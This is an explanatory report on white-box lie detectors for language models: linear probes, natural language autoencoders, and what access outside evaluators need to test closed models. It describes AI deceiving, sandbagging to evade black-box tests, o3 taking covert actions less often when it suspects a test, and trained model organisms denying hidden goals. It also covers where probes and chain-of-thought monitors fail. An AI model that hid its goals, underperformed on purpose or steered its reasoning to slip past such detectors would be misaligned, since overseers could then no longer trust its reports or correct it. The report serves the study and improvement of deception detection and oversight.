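# Access to model internals for AI lie detection by outside evaluators

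## What a white-box lie detector is and who can run one

A white-box lie detector for a language model is a program that reads the numbers inside the model while the model processes a statement, and uses them to estimate whether the statement is a lie. A fact-checker instead compares the statement with the world, and a text monitor looks only at what the model wrote. Researchers want more than these two methods for safety testing because a model with a hidden goal could pass a test by answering falsely, and the wording of its answers might not reveal this. *Truthful AI* (2021) sketched a detector that would look for a mismatch between a system's statements and its beliefs. Research groups have since built working versions, which do well in some settings and badly in others.

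### Weights, layers and activations

A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes such a network as layers of connected nodes. Information flows from one layer to the next, and each layer turns it into a more abstract representation. Every connection has a strength, a number called a weight. Large models have billions of weights, which training adjusts whenever the model makes errors. After training, the weights stay the same for every user and question. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and alter the model.

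Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes a text. At each layer, each token gets its own list of them, usually thousands of numbers long, so a reply of 200 tokens produces 200 such lists per layer. Changing a word in the prompt also changes the activations after it. The weights are like the formulas in a spreadsheet, which stay fixed, while the activations are like the values in the intermediate cells, which depend on what someone typed in. Someone who can see only the model's output can't see its weights or activations.

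### A lie and an honest mistake

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. This is an honest mistake if the model learned the wrong fact in training. It is a lie if the model would answer "Canberra" when asked the same question plainly, but says "Sydney" because its instructions reward that answer. The wording of the reply is identical in both cases. A model that learned the wrong fact can also lie by saying "Canberra" in order to mislead, even though that answer is correct. A fact-checker would flag the honest mistake and the first lie, but miss the second lie.

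*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lying from inaccuracy. A model lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement; it is inaccurate when the belief itself is false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, instead targets "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. This is a more practical target for a detector because a model's purpose is harder to determine than its belief, but it doesn't cover deception through true but misleading statements.

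"Belief" is shorthand here, so researchers have to say how they would recognise one. Ren and colleagues ask the model about the same proposition three times without any pressure, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the answers conflict, they record no belief and do not count a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three grounds for attributing a belief: the conversation contains clear evidence for the fact, the model gives the other answer once the incentive to lie is gone, or the model could not have done well in training without absorbing the fact.

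In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that such tests are conclusive. A prompt meant to provoke a lie may change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is sincere. A model playing a dishonest character may be following instructions with no intent to mislead anyone. And a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may do so by reflex, with nothing inside it that corresponds to knowing the answers are wrong. These objections apply to every lie detector, because someone has to label the examples it learns from.

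The case for examining a model's internals depends on the premise, stated in FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), that a deceptive model's internal computations represent its deception somewhere. Keeping a false story consistent across many situations probably requires some record of the truth. FAR.AI concedes that the premise is weaker for reflexive answers, because a model could learn to answer "No" to "Are you misaligned?" without any internal representation of the truth.

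Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their detector on two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that detectors can be tested on them. Both models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one is lying. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure and a reader could not tell from the text which model was lying. The detector could still tell the two apart by their activations.

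### How to build a linear probe

The usual white-box detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property, such as whether a statement is a lie. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which applies logistic regression to the activations at one layer.

Building a white-box lie detector starts with examples of a model being honest and lying. For example, in *Did you lie?* (2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving gave a model standing instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. They asked it which country a famous city is in, and kept only the samples where the model answered a neutral version of the question correctly. Then they asked, "did you lie in the last message?", and threw out any case where the model had been honest but said it had lied. This left a set of exchanges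 labelled honest or dishonest.

Next, the builder runs each exchange through the model and saves the activations from a chosen layer at the token where the model answers yes or no. An older method, which Cooney and colleagues call the Apollo probe, uses no follow-up question and instead scores each token of the reply and takes the average. The choice of layer greatly affects how well a probe works. Boxo and Yoo (2025) found in *Caught in the Act* that probes did no better than chance in the early layers, did best in the middle layers and declined slightly towards the final layers.

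The builder then fits a formula to the recordings:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of coefficients of the same length (geometrically, a direction in the space of activations), and *b* is an offset. The sigmoid function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting searches for the *w* and *b* that bring *p* close to 1 on the lies and close to 0 on the honest replies. The standard penalty, cross-entropy, is −ln *p* for each lie and −ln(1 − *p*) for each honest reply, so it penalizes a confident error far more than a hesitant one.

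Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Take a model whose chosen layer holds only three activations, a = (0.8, −0.2, 1.1), and a probe with w = (1.5, 0.5, −0.4) and b = −0.3. Then

$$w \cdot a + b = (1.5)(0.8) + (0.5)(-0.2) + (-0.4)(1.1) - 0.3 = 1.20 - 0.10 - 0.44 - 0.30 = 0.36$$

and σ(0.36) is about 0.59. The first activation pushes the score towards "lie", and the other two pull it back a little.

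A score of 0.59 can be read as a 59% chance that the reply is a lie only if lies are about as common in use as they were in the training examples. Builders often make lies half of those examples, but lies may be rare in ordinary traffic. So in practice the builder picks a threshold and flags every reply that scores above it.

The threshold determines the false positive rate, which is the share of honest responses that the detector wrongly flags as lies. Cooney and colleagues set theirs so that the probe flagged 1% of responses to everyday requests, on the assumption that those responses were honest. If a builder scores 1,000 such responses and ten score above 0.80, a threshold of 0.80 gives a false positive rate of 1%. The reply that scored 0.59 would then pass, but a threshold of 0.50 would flag it. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest replies. Even at a 1% rate,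 a service that sends a million honest replies a day would produce 10,000 false alarms daily.

Probes take little compute to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model generates the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. Some probes are larger, and the most elaborate one in *Telling FIBS* is a small neural network that reads six layers and many tokens at once.

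Under all of these designs, each detector is tied to one model. The direction *w* has meaning only among the activations of the model it was fitted on. Cooney and colleagues trained a new detector for every model they studied, including each altered version of the same base model.

### Kinds of access

Whether someone can build or run a probe therefore depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds extras such as the raw chain of thought (the model's unedited written reasoning, which users often see only in summary), the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token, or permission to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on one's own examples. With white-box access, they can read, and sometimes change, the activations, the weights or the gradients (numbers showing how a small change inside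 the model would alter its output).

An evaluator can have white-box access without a copy of the model's weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator runs whatever analysis they like through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

Papers define "grey-box" access differently. Casper and colleagues count some viewing of activations as grey-box access, as do Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, uses the term for access to logs, prompts and records of the model's actions, but not to its internals. An audit described as "grey-box" therefore may or may not have included access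 to activations, which a probe needs. For lie detection, it is useful to count anyone who can read the activations, directly or through a service, as having white-box access.

The developer of a closed model, such as Google's Gemini, keeps the weights private and lets others use the model over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as those in the Llama and Qwen families. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a fuller standard, under which the developer also supplies the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), an account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. To count as open source, an open-weight model also needs a licence that lets everyone freely use, study, modify and share it. A probe requires only the weights and working code.

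### Who normally has what

Four parties matter in what follows: the developer, the outside evaluator, the regulator and the independent researcher.

The developer trained the model and has full access to it. Google DeepMind has used this access to put probes into the live version of Gemini, its closed model, as Kramár and colleagues report. Those probes are built to detect requests that would help with cyberattacks, not lies, but they have the same components as a lie detector: a layer, a direction and a threshold.

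An outside evaluator is a person or organization that tests a model but does not work for its developer. Charnock and colleagues write that developers often restrict such evaluators to black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought added. Evaluators' time is also short. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products, and that developers who grant more access usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. A few evaluators have worked inside a developer's own systems.

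A regulator is a public authority with powers over the developer. Regulators usually start with little access to the model, though some laws provide for more. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses an external regulator called in after an incident as its standard example of an investigator with black-box access, who can get deeper access only if the holder of the model cooperates.

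Independent researchers, such as those at universities and nonprofits, choose their own questions and have no arrangement with the developer. They have only a customer's access to closed models but can do nearly everything with an open-weight model that its developer can, which is why so much of the published work on lie detection uses open-weight models. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 of them, the largest with about a trillion parameters. An organisation can be both an outside evaluator and an independent researcher. The UK institute tests closed models before release, but it used open-weight models for its lie-detection study.

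Outsiders cannot run a white-box lie detector on a closed model by themselves, because the model's activations are computed on servers the developer controls. When an evaluator sends the model a question, the service returns text but not the activations. Running the same transcript through an open-weight model does not help, because that yields the other model's activations, and the same sentence can be a lie for one model and honest for another. Publishing the probe would not be enough either, since an outsider with *w*, *b*, the threshold and the full conversation would still need the activations *a* to compute the score.

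## Working out which internals a detector needs

An outside evaluator who wants to test a closed model for lying first has to tell the developer what to provide. Asking for "white-box access" is too vague, since it could mean anything from one layer's activations to a copy of the weights. The evaluator can be more exact by working out what each step requires, in order: training a detector, choosing its layer and threshold, running it, and investigating whatever it flags.

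### From training a probe to investigating a flag

To train a probe, the evaluator needs labelled replies and the target model's activations on them. A few examples can be enough. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), two pairs of contrasting answers set the direction of one probe. Another probe, which had to work while the model was still writing, needed seven scenarios. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained probes on 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model.

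The evaluator also needs to control the whole conversation, including the model's turns. Many detectors read activations on words that the evaluator wrote on the model's behalf, which is called prefilling. One probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reads the activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer filled in as "No". *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a similar exchange, in which the model appears to confirm that it was truthful. Adding this exchange improved detection in Llama models on two of three datasets but worsened it in Qwen models, so an evaluator would have to test the target model with and without it.

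For two of their probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues run each conversation twice, once with the lie filled in and once with the truthful answer. They subtract the second score from the first at each of six layers and take the average:

$$\bar{s}(x) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\ell}\left[\sigma\big(s_\ell(x_{\text{lie}})\big) - \sigma\big(s_\ell(x_{\text{truthful}})\big)\right]$$

Here $s_\ell$ is the raw score of the probe at layer ℓ, before the sigmoid σ. If the six probes average 0.8 on the lie and 0.3 on the truthful answer, the combined score is 0.5. This method works only if the evaluator knows the truthful answer and the developer's service accepts replies that the model did not write.

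The evaluator next has to choose a layer, which requires reading many of them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the layers selected for ten probes on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, range from 18 to 36. The standard selection procedure had picked layers 4 and 5 for two of these probes, where they did little better than chance on most tests. If a developer offers a single layer fixed in advance, it may well be the wrong one.

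Setting the threshold also requires activations on ordinary replies, with the same follow-up question attached if the probe uses one. More replies give a more precise estimate of how often the threshold flags ordinary replies. If it flags 1% of 1,000 replies, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.3 percentage points. With 100 replies, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, as large as the rate itself.

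Running the finished probe requires only one layer's activations, at the tokens the probe reads. The developer could even compute the probe's score and return only that. But if the model changes after the probe is built, the probe may no longer work on it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly in the 20 working days before its release, so the version the evaluator tested may differ from the one the public gets.

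When the probe flags a reply, the evaluator needs a way to find out why. Reading the raw chain of thought is an easy first step. Other follow-ups involve changing the model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team built models that deliberately underperformed (sandbagged) and evaded black-box tests by imitating weaker models. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden ability in all of these models. The auditors also tried probes but had too much trouble calibrating and validating them to fully trust the results. An evaluator who suspects a hidden ability and has correct answers to train on would therefore do better to ask for fine-tuning access than for activations.

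An evaluator can also change the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. The evaluator can use steering to suppress evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and then watch what the model does. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Anthropic did this with two Claude models and saw some kinds of misbehaviour increase.

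### What each kind of access permits

The table runs roughly from the least access to the most.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | A method it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Send prompts and read replies | Have a second language model judge whether a reply is a lie |
| Raw chain of thought | Read the model's unedited reasoning | Look for a stated plan to deceive, or a stated suspicion of being tested |
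| Token probabilities | See how likely the model found each possible next token | Ask unrelated yes/no questions after a suspected lie and classify the probabilities of the answers, one of the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested |
| Readable activations | Record the numbers at chosen layers and tokens | Train and run a linear probe |
| Steerable activations | Change those numbers while the model runs | Suppress evaluation awareness and see whether behaviour gets worse |
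| Gradients | See how small internal changes would alter the output | Search efficiently for prompts that make the model fail |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Bring out an ability that the model was hiding |
| Reduced-safeguard variants and training checkpoints | Test versions with less safety training, or from earlier in training | Check whether safety training removed a tendency or only hid it |
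| Full weights | Run, copy and alter the model without restriction | Build a natural language autoencoder |

Developers can provide these kinds of access separately. For example, Charnock and colleagues class reduced-safeguard variants and checkpoints as black-box access, because an evaluator may do no more than send them prompts. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an interface without giving them the weights. Asking for particular rows of the table is therefore better than asking for everything down to a certain row.

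A linear probe needs a model's activations but not its weights, so the developer can compute the activations on its own servers and the evaluator can do the rest. For their probes, Goyal and colleagues averaged a layer's activations over each reply and compressed the result to 256 numbers. Using 3,000 transcripts, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 with these numbers from one layer, the text, and a summary of its token probabilities. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers had the weights of all four models they studied, but a developer could have computed the 256 numbers for them.

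### Natural language autoencoders

Some methods do need the weights, most clearly the natural language autoencoder. It turns activations into readable text, so an investigator can look for things that no one thought to train a probe on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic builds one and reports its use in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

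The autoencoder has two modules. A verbalizer takes an activation and writes a description of it. A reconstructor takes the description, without seeing the activation, and tries to recover the original numbers. If it comes close, the description must have carried much of the information in the activation. Building the pair takes three steps:

1. Both modules start as copies of the target model. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study.
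2. The builders give both modules a warm start. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation where a word should be. So another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarises many snippets of text. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the target's activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
3. The two modules then train together on new activations, without summaries. The verbalizer writes a description, the reconstructor guesses the activation from it, and the builders measure the error. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

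If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and AR(*z*) the reconstructor's guess, the error and the usual measure of quality are:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's error to the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$. If the reconstructor's error is 0.3 and the error from guessing the average is 1.0, the FVE is 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders had an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and ended between 0.6 and 0.8.

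This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two modules could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the descriptions contain many false details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers put more trust in broad themes and in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

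The reconstructor can also steer the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model switched to rhyming on "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

An outsider could hardly build such an autoencoder through a service that only reads activations, because the service would supply *h*, the activation to describe, but no copy of the target from which to make the two modules. Training also takes a lot of computing power. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, the joint training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each autoencoder also reads only one layer, and the choice of layer can affect what it detects. In one audit exercise, an autoencoder trained on a layer near the middle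 of the model picked up the hidden motive the auditors were looking for, while autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model's layers did not.

Evaluators may not need a copy of the target model to turn its activations into text. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a verbalizer built on a different, openly available model, with a small trained adapter that converts the target's stored activations into inputs for that model. On questions about texts that Llama-3.1-8B had processed, answers from a Qwen verbalizer scored 0.369 for similarity to the correct answer, compared with 0.379 for a verbalizer based on Llama itself.

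The adapter method is still far from being a lie detector for a closed frontier model. Training used hundreds of thousands of examples, each at most 64 tokens long, and every target model and layer needed a new adapter. The largest target had 34 billion parameters, and none of the tests involved lying. The adapter was also first trained to reproduce the text the target had just read. This invites what *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as the usual objection to verbalizers, that they may simply be rewriting the input, which an evaluator already has. The paper's own test avoids this problem by using models trained to conceal a secret word. When three such models read identical text, the verbalizer gave a different answer for each, so it must have picked up something beyond the text.

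An evaluator could more realistically ask the developer to run an autoencoder it has already built and share the descriptions. One autoencoder may work for several versions of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders kept working on lightly fine-tuned versions of their original models, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest. Because the evaluator would be relying on the developer's tool, it should at least ask for the autoencoder's FVE on the version under test.

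### Editing the reasoning of o3

To answer some questions, an evaluator has to change the model's reasoning as well as read it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, ran such an experiment with OpenAI on o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it acts. The researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that mattered to the task, to find out whether o3 behaved better when it suspected it was being tested.

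Reading the chain of thought could show only that o3 took fewer covert actions when it suspected a test, not that the suspicion was the cause, because the scenarios that make a model suspicious may differ in other ways from those that don't. So the researchers edited the reasoning. When they removed the passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both results suggest that the suspicion itself reduced covert actions, though only partly, since inserting the passages cut them by about a quarter.

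Apollo Research uses this experiment to argue for white-box access, but the researchers changed only the text of the model's reasoning. To repeat it, an evaluator would need a service that lets them edit the reasoning and have the model continue from there, but would not need access to activations. Being able to read the reasoning would not be enough. If a model suspects a test without writing it down, the evaluator has no text to remove and would need to steer the model's activations instead.

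### How much to ask for

The case for asking for more than text goes back to 2024, when Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was too little for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far too many inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses. Black-box tests can show that a fault exists, but they reveal little about its cause and are poor evidence that a model has no faults. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had received black-box access and some documentation. Google had told EU lawmakers in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better check than direct access to source code.

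One of their examples is sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. An auditor with only text can collect conversations in which the model seems to treat conservatives and liberals alike, while an auditor with activations can check whether a classifier can tell from them which kind of user the model is talking to. If no classifier can, that is much stronger evidence that the model will not pander to users based on their politics, because it lacks the information it would need to do so.

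Much of the paper's other evidence came from adversarial attacks, in which gradients help an attacker find inputs that make a model fail. The paper also acknowledged that methods for interpreting a model's internals were still immature. The argument therefore shows that auditors need more than black-box access, but not which internals a lie detector needs.

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, partly to give content to the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. Each level includes the ones below it:

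- AL1 is black-box access before release. It includes the chain of thought, checkpoints, variants without safety training and the ability to switch off safety filters, for at least 20 working days.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model samples its words, and the responses of the safety filters.
- AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom training objective, and detailed information about the training data, over a longer period.

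The levels also cover documents, such as internal evaluation reports. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. They describe AL3 as experimental because they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

The levels fit lie detection poorly. Activations are available only at AL3, so an evaluator who accepts AL2 cannot run a probe. An evaluator who asks for AL3 is also asking for gradients, custom training and details of the training data, none of which a probe uses. But Charnock and colleagues allow developers to mix levels, so a developer could offer AL2 plus readable activations.

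In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, published their own minimum for access, which consists of the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, variants with reduced safeguards, all relevant tools and the activations. If a developer uses steering to reduce evaluation awareness in its own tests, they want outside evaluators to have an equivalent, in line with a broader rule of access parity. Apollo Research evaluates models for AI companies, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. But the list is reasonable for an evaluator who is looking for any sign that a model might escape human control and can't know in advance where that sign will appear.

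Developers turn down long lists of requested internals. Goyal and colleagues write that companies resist giving access because they fear exposing trade secrets and private information. The fear has some basis, since even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Casper and colleagues add that, without a legal requirement, developers have strong incentives to limit what auditors get. Charnock and colleagues borrow a safeguard from other industries called "least privilege", which means giving auditors only what their task requires. Evaluators can apply the same rule to their requests by stating the claim they want to test and asking for the least access needed to test it.

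The measurements by Goyal and colleagues support this approach. They gave their probes access first to text, then to token probabilities, and then to one layer after another, starting from the output. The first layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The researchers never tested a middle layer by itself, so these results don't show that the layer nearest the output is the best one. But an evaluator who has been able to choose the layers gives up little by requesting only one or a few.

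On one of the four models, Mistral, however, the probes kept improving as deeper layers became available, so a minimum worked out on one model may be too low for another. These figures also apply only to the kind of lie used in training. On kinds of lies absent from the training data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access, and for one kind, extra layers made the results slightly worse. If a probe fails on new kinds of lies, asking for more layers is unlikely to fix it.

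The least access therefore depends on the claim. To report how often a model says it suspects a test, an evaluator needs the raw chain of thought. To report how often a probe flags the model's answers, the evaluator needs readable activations. A claim that the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test calls for editable reasoning or steering, and a claim that the model is not hiding an ability calls for fine-tuning. A request for a probe study could look like this:

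- **Model:** the version intended for release, unchanged until the study ends.
- **Inputs:** complete conversations written by the evaluator, including the system prompt and the model's own turns.
- **Setup:** activations at ten layers, spread from the early middle of the model to near the output, for 3,000 labelled transcripts and 1,000 ordinary replies.
- **Test:** activations at the one layer chosen during setup, for the evaluator's own test conversations.
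- **Follow-up:** the raw chain of thought for every flagged reply, and steering on those conversations if the share of flagged replies exceeds a limit agreed in advance.

The request does not include gradients, fine-tuning or the weights. The terms for follow-up access belong in the request from the start, because an evaluator who asks for steering only after the detector flags something will be negotiating when the developer has the most reason to refuse.

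## Measuring what is lost without access to internals

If a developer refuses to supply activations, an outside evaluator can either use a detector that needs only the model's text, or its text and token probabilities, or run white-box experiments on open-weight models and argue that the results carry over to the closed one. How much the evaluator loses depends on how much activations add to a careful reading of the text. Independent researchers can measure this only on open-weight models, where they can compare every kind of access on the same lies.

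### What a probe adds to a text monitor

An early result made activations look very valuable. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that Apollo Research built for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers trained them on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on replies to simple roleplaying scenarios. The tests included a trading bot that hid its insider trading, a dishonest car salesman and a model that deliberately underperformed in safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of replies in unrelated chats, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still considered them too weak to be a robust defence, and noted that they sometimes reacted to the topic of deception rather than to an intent to deceive.

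Cooney and colleagues later rebuilt the probe and found that the released code did not match the published method. The method averages the token scores within each reply, then sets a threshold that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across replies. With the threshold corrected, the catch rate on the roleplaying test fell from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so the error does not affect the range of 0.96 to 0.999.

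Even a correct catch rate doesn't show how much the activations contributed, because a monitor that only reads the transcript might have caught the same lies. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, proposed a score for this in July 2025. They compare a monitor that has only the text with one that also has the probe's output for each token, and take the difference in performance *P*:

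$$\text{boost} = P(\text{text} + \text{probe}) - P(\text{text})$$

A probe is useful to the extent that it catches lies the text monitor misses. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 lies, a probe that catches 80 lies, all among those 90, adds nothing. A probe that catches only 30 is worth having if five of them are among the ten the monitor missed. Parrack and colleagues found "weak but encouraging" boosts from the probes that existed then.

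A boost also depends on how good the text monitor is. In the experiments of Goyal and colleagues, described in the previous section, one layer of activations raised AUROC by 0.13 over a very weak monitor, a small neural network that received compressed counts of the tokens in the question and the reply. Unlike a language model, such a network can't check a fact or follow an argument. With such a weak monitor, more data did not make up for missing activations, since 3,000 transcripts without them gave an AUROC of 0.90 and 100 transcripts with one layer gave 0.92. The loss also varied between models. The reply text alone gave 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral.

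*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes for true and false statements with classifiers that use only the wording. Both were trained on statements about cities and tested on negated statements about Spanish–English translations. The wording classifier scored 0.50, no better than guessing, while the probes on Llama 2 activations scored 0.96 and 0.99. So the activations carry information about truth that the wording lacks. But a language model acting as a judge may also know which translations are correct, without access to the activations.

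### Prompted liars and trained liars

Apollo's tests used a model that lied because of the situation its prompt described. Safety researchers worry more about a model that learns a goal in training and hides it without being told to. In the UK institute's "Did you lie?" study, Cooney and colleagues tested the same detectors on both kinds of liar.

To test prompted lying, the researchers used only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked each question twice, once with one of 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and once with one of 64 that encouraged lying through pressure, roleplay or direct instruction. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its story if challenged. The researchers ran this test on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and about 1 trillion parameters.

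For the trained liars, the researchers first surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Detector scores are hard to interpret when a model may not believe its statements are false, so the researchers built 13 new organisms from two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. For each one, they wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected the model's replies, had another model edit them for consistency, and then fine-tuned the original model on the edited replies without the system prompt.

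One organism, for example, believes that the user is a woman and tailors its answers accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender. To check that the model held this belief, the researchers kept only the replies in which the belief appeared in the chain of thought. They also set tasks outside the training data that depend on the belief without asking about it. In one, the user wants "I went to the bakery" translated into French, where the participle changes with the speaker's gender. The organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained gender in 78% of such cases, and those built on Qwen 3.5 27B in 60%. Even an organism that always held the belief would not reach 100%, because it might still give a neutral answer.

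The researchers compared four detectors. A judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the transcript and the chain of thought, but not the system prompt. The Apollo probe and the researchers' own did-you-lie probe read activations. The fourth detector used the token probabilities of the answers to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so a detector that flags nothing scores 0.5.

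| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lying | Prompted lying, Llama 3.3 70B | Trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Text and chain of thought | 0.95 and 0.97 on the two Qwen base models | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Apollo probe | Activations | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Did-you-lie probe | Activations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Token probabilities | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

*Apart from the judge's prompted scores and the Llama column, the figures are medians.*

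On prompted lying, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, which seemed promising for frontier systems. On models trained to lie, however, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector did about as well as guessing, and the did-you-lie probe kept only part of its accuracy. An evaluator who had worked to get access to activations and then used the Apollo probe with its standard threshold would have learned almost nothing about these models.

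Part of the problem was the threshold, which had been set using everyday requests. The Apollo probe still tended to score the trained liars' lies higher than their honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.75, but this threshold separated the two poorly. An evaluator with labelled examples of the same kind of lie could have recovered some accuracy by adjusting it. That is rarely possible in a real audit, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance what the model is hiding.

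To find out why the detectors failed, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret as a system prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than chance, so they failed on this style of lie whether or not the model had been trained to tell it. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower score on the trained one. Good results on prompted lies are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will do on a model whose training made it lie.

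### Reading the chain of thought

The judge model's accuracy also fell, from at least 0.95 on the two base models to 0.82 on the model organisms made from them, but the judge still did far better than the other three. It needs no activations, so an outside evaluator can run it with grey-box access if the developer provides the raw chain of thought. On these figures, an evaluator who can get only one additional kind of access should ask for the chain of thought.

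But the comparison favours the judge. The researchers selected replies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so a detector that reads reasoning was bound to do well. They also didn't ask the models to keep incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning. A model that deceives without saying so in its reasoning would be harder for the judge to catch, and this is one of the main reasons for wanting access to internals. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that developers have several times accidentally put training pressure on the chain of thought, which could teach a model to leave signs of deception out of its reasoning.

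Llama 3.3 70B answers without a written chain of thought, and the judge was barely better than guessing on its replies. It did little better on two Gemma 3 models, with scores of 0.59 and 0.60. These scores may understate what a text judge can do, because the researchers set its threshold by hand and counted a reply as a lie only if the judge was nearly certain. Still, internals seem to add most when the evaluator can't see any reasoning. Many outsiders are close to that position with closed models, since the developer shows them only a summary of the reasoning.

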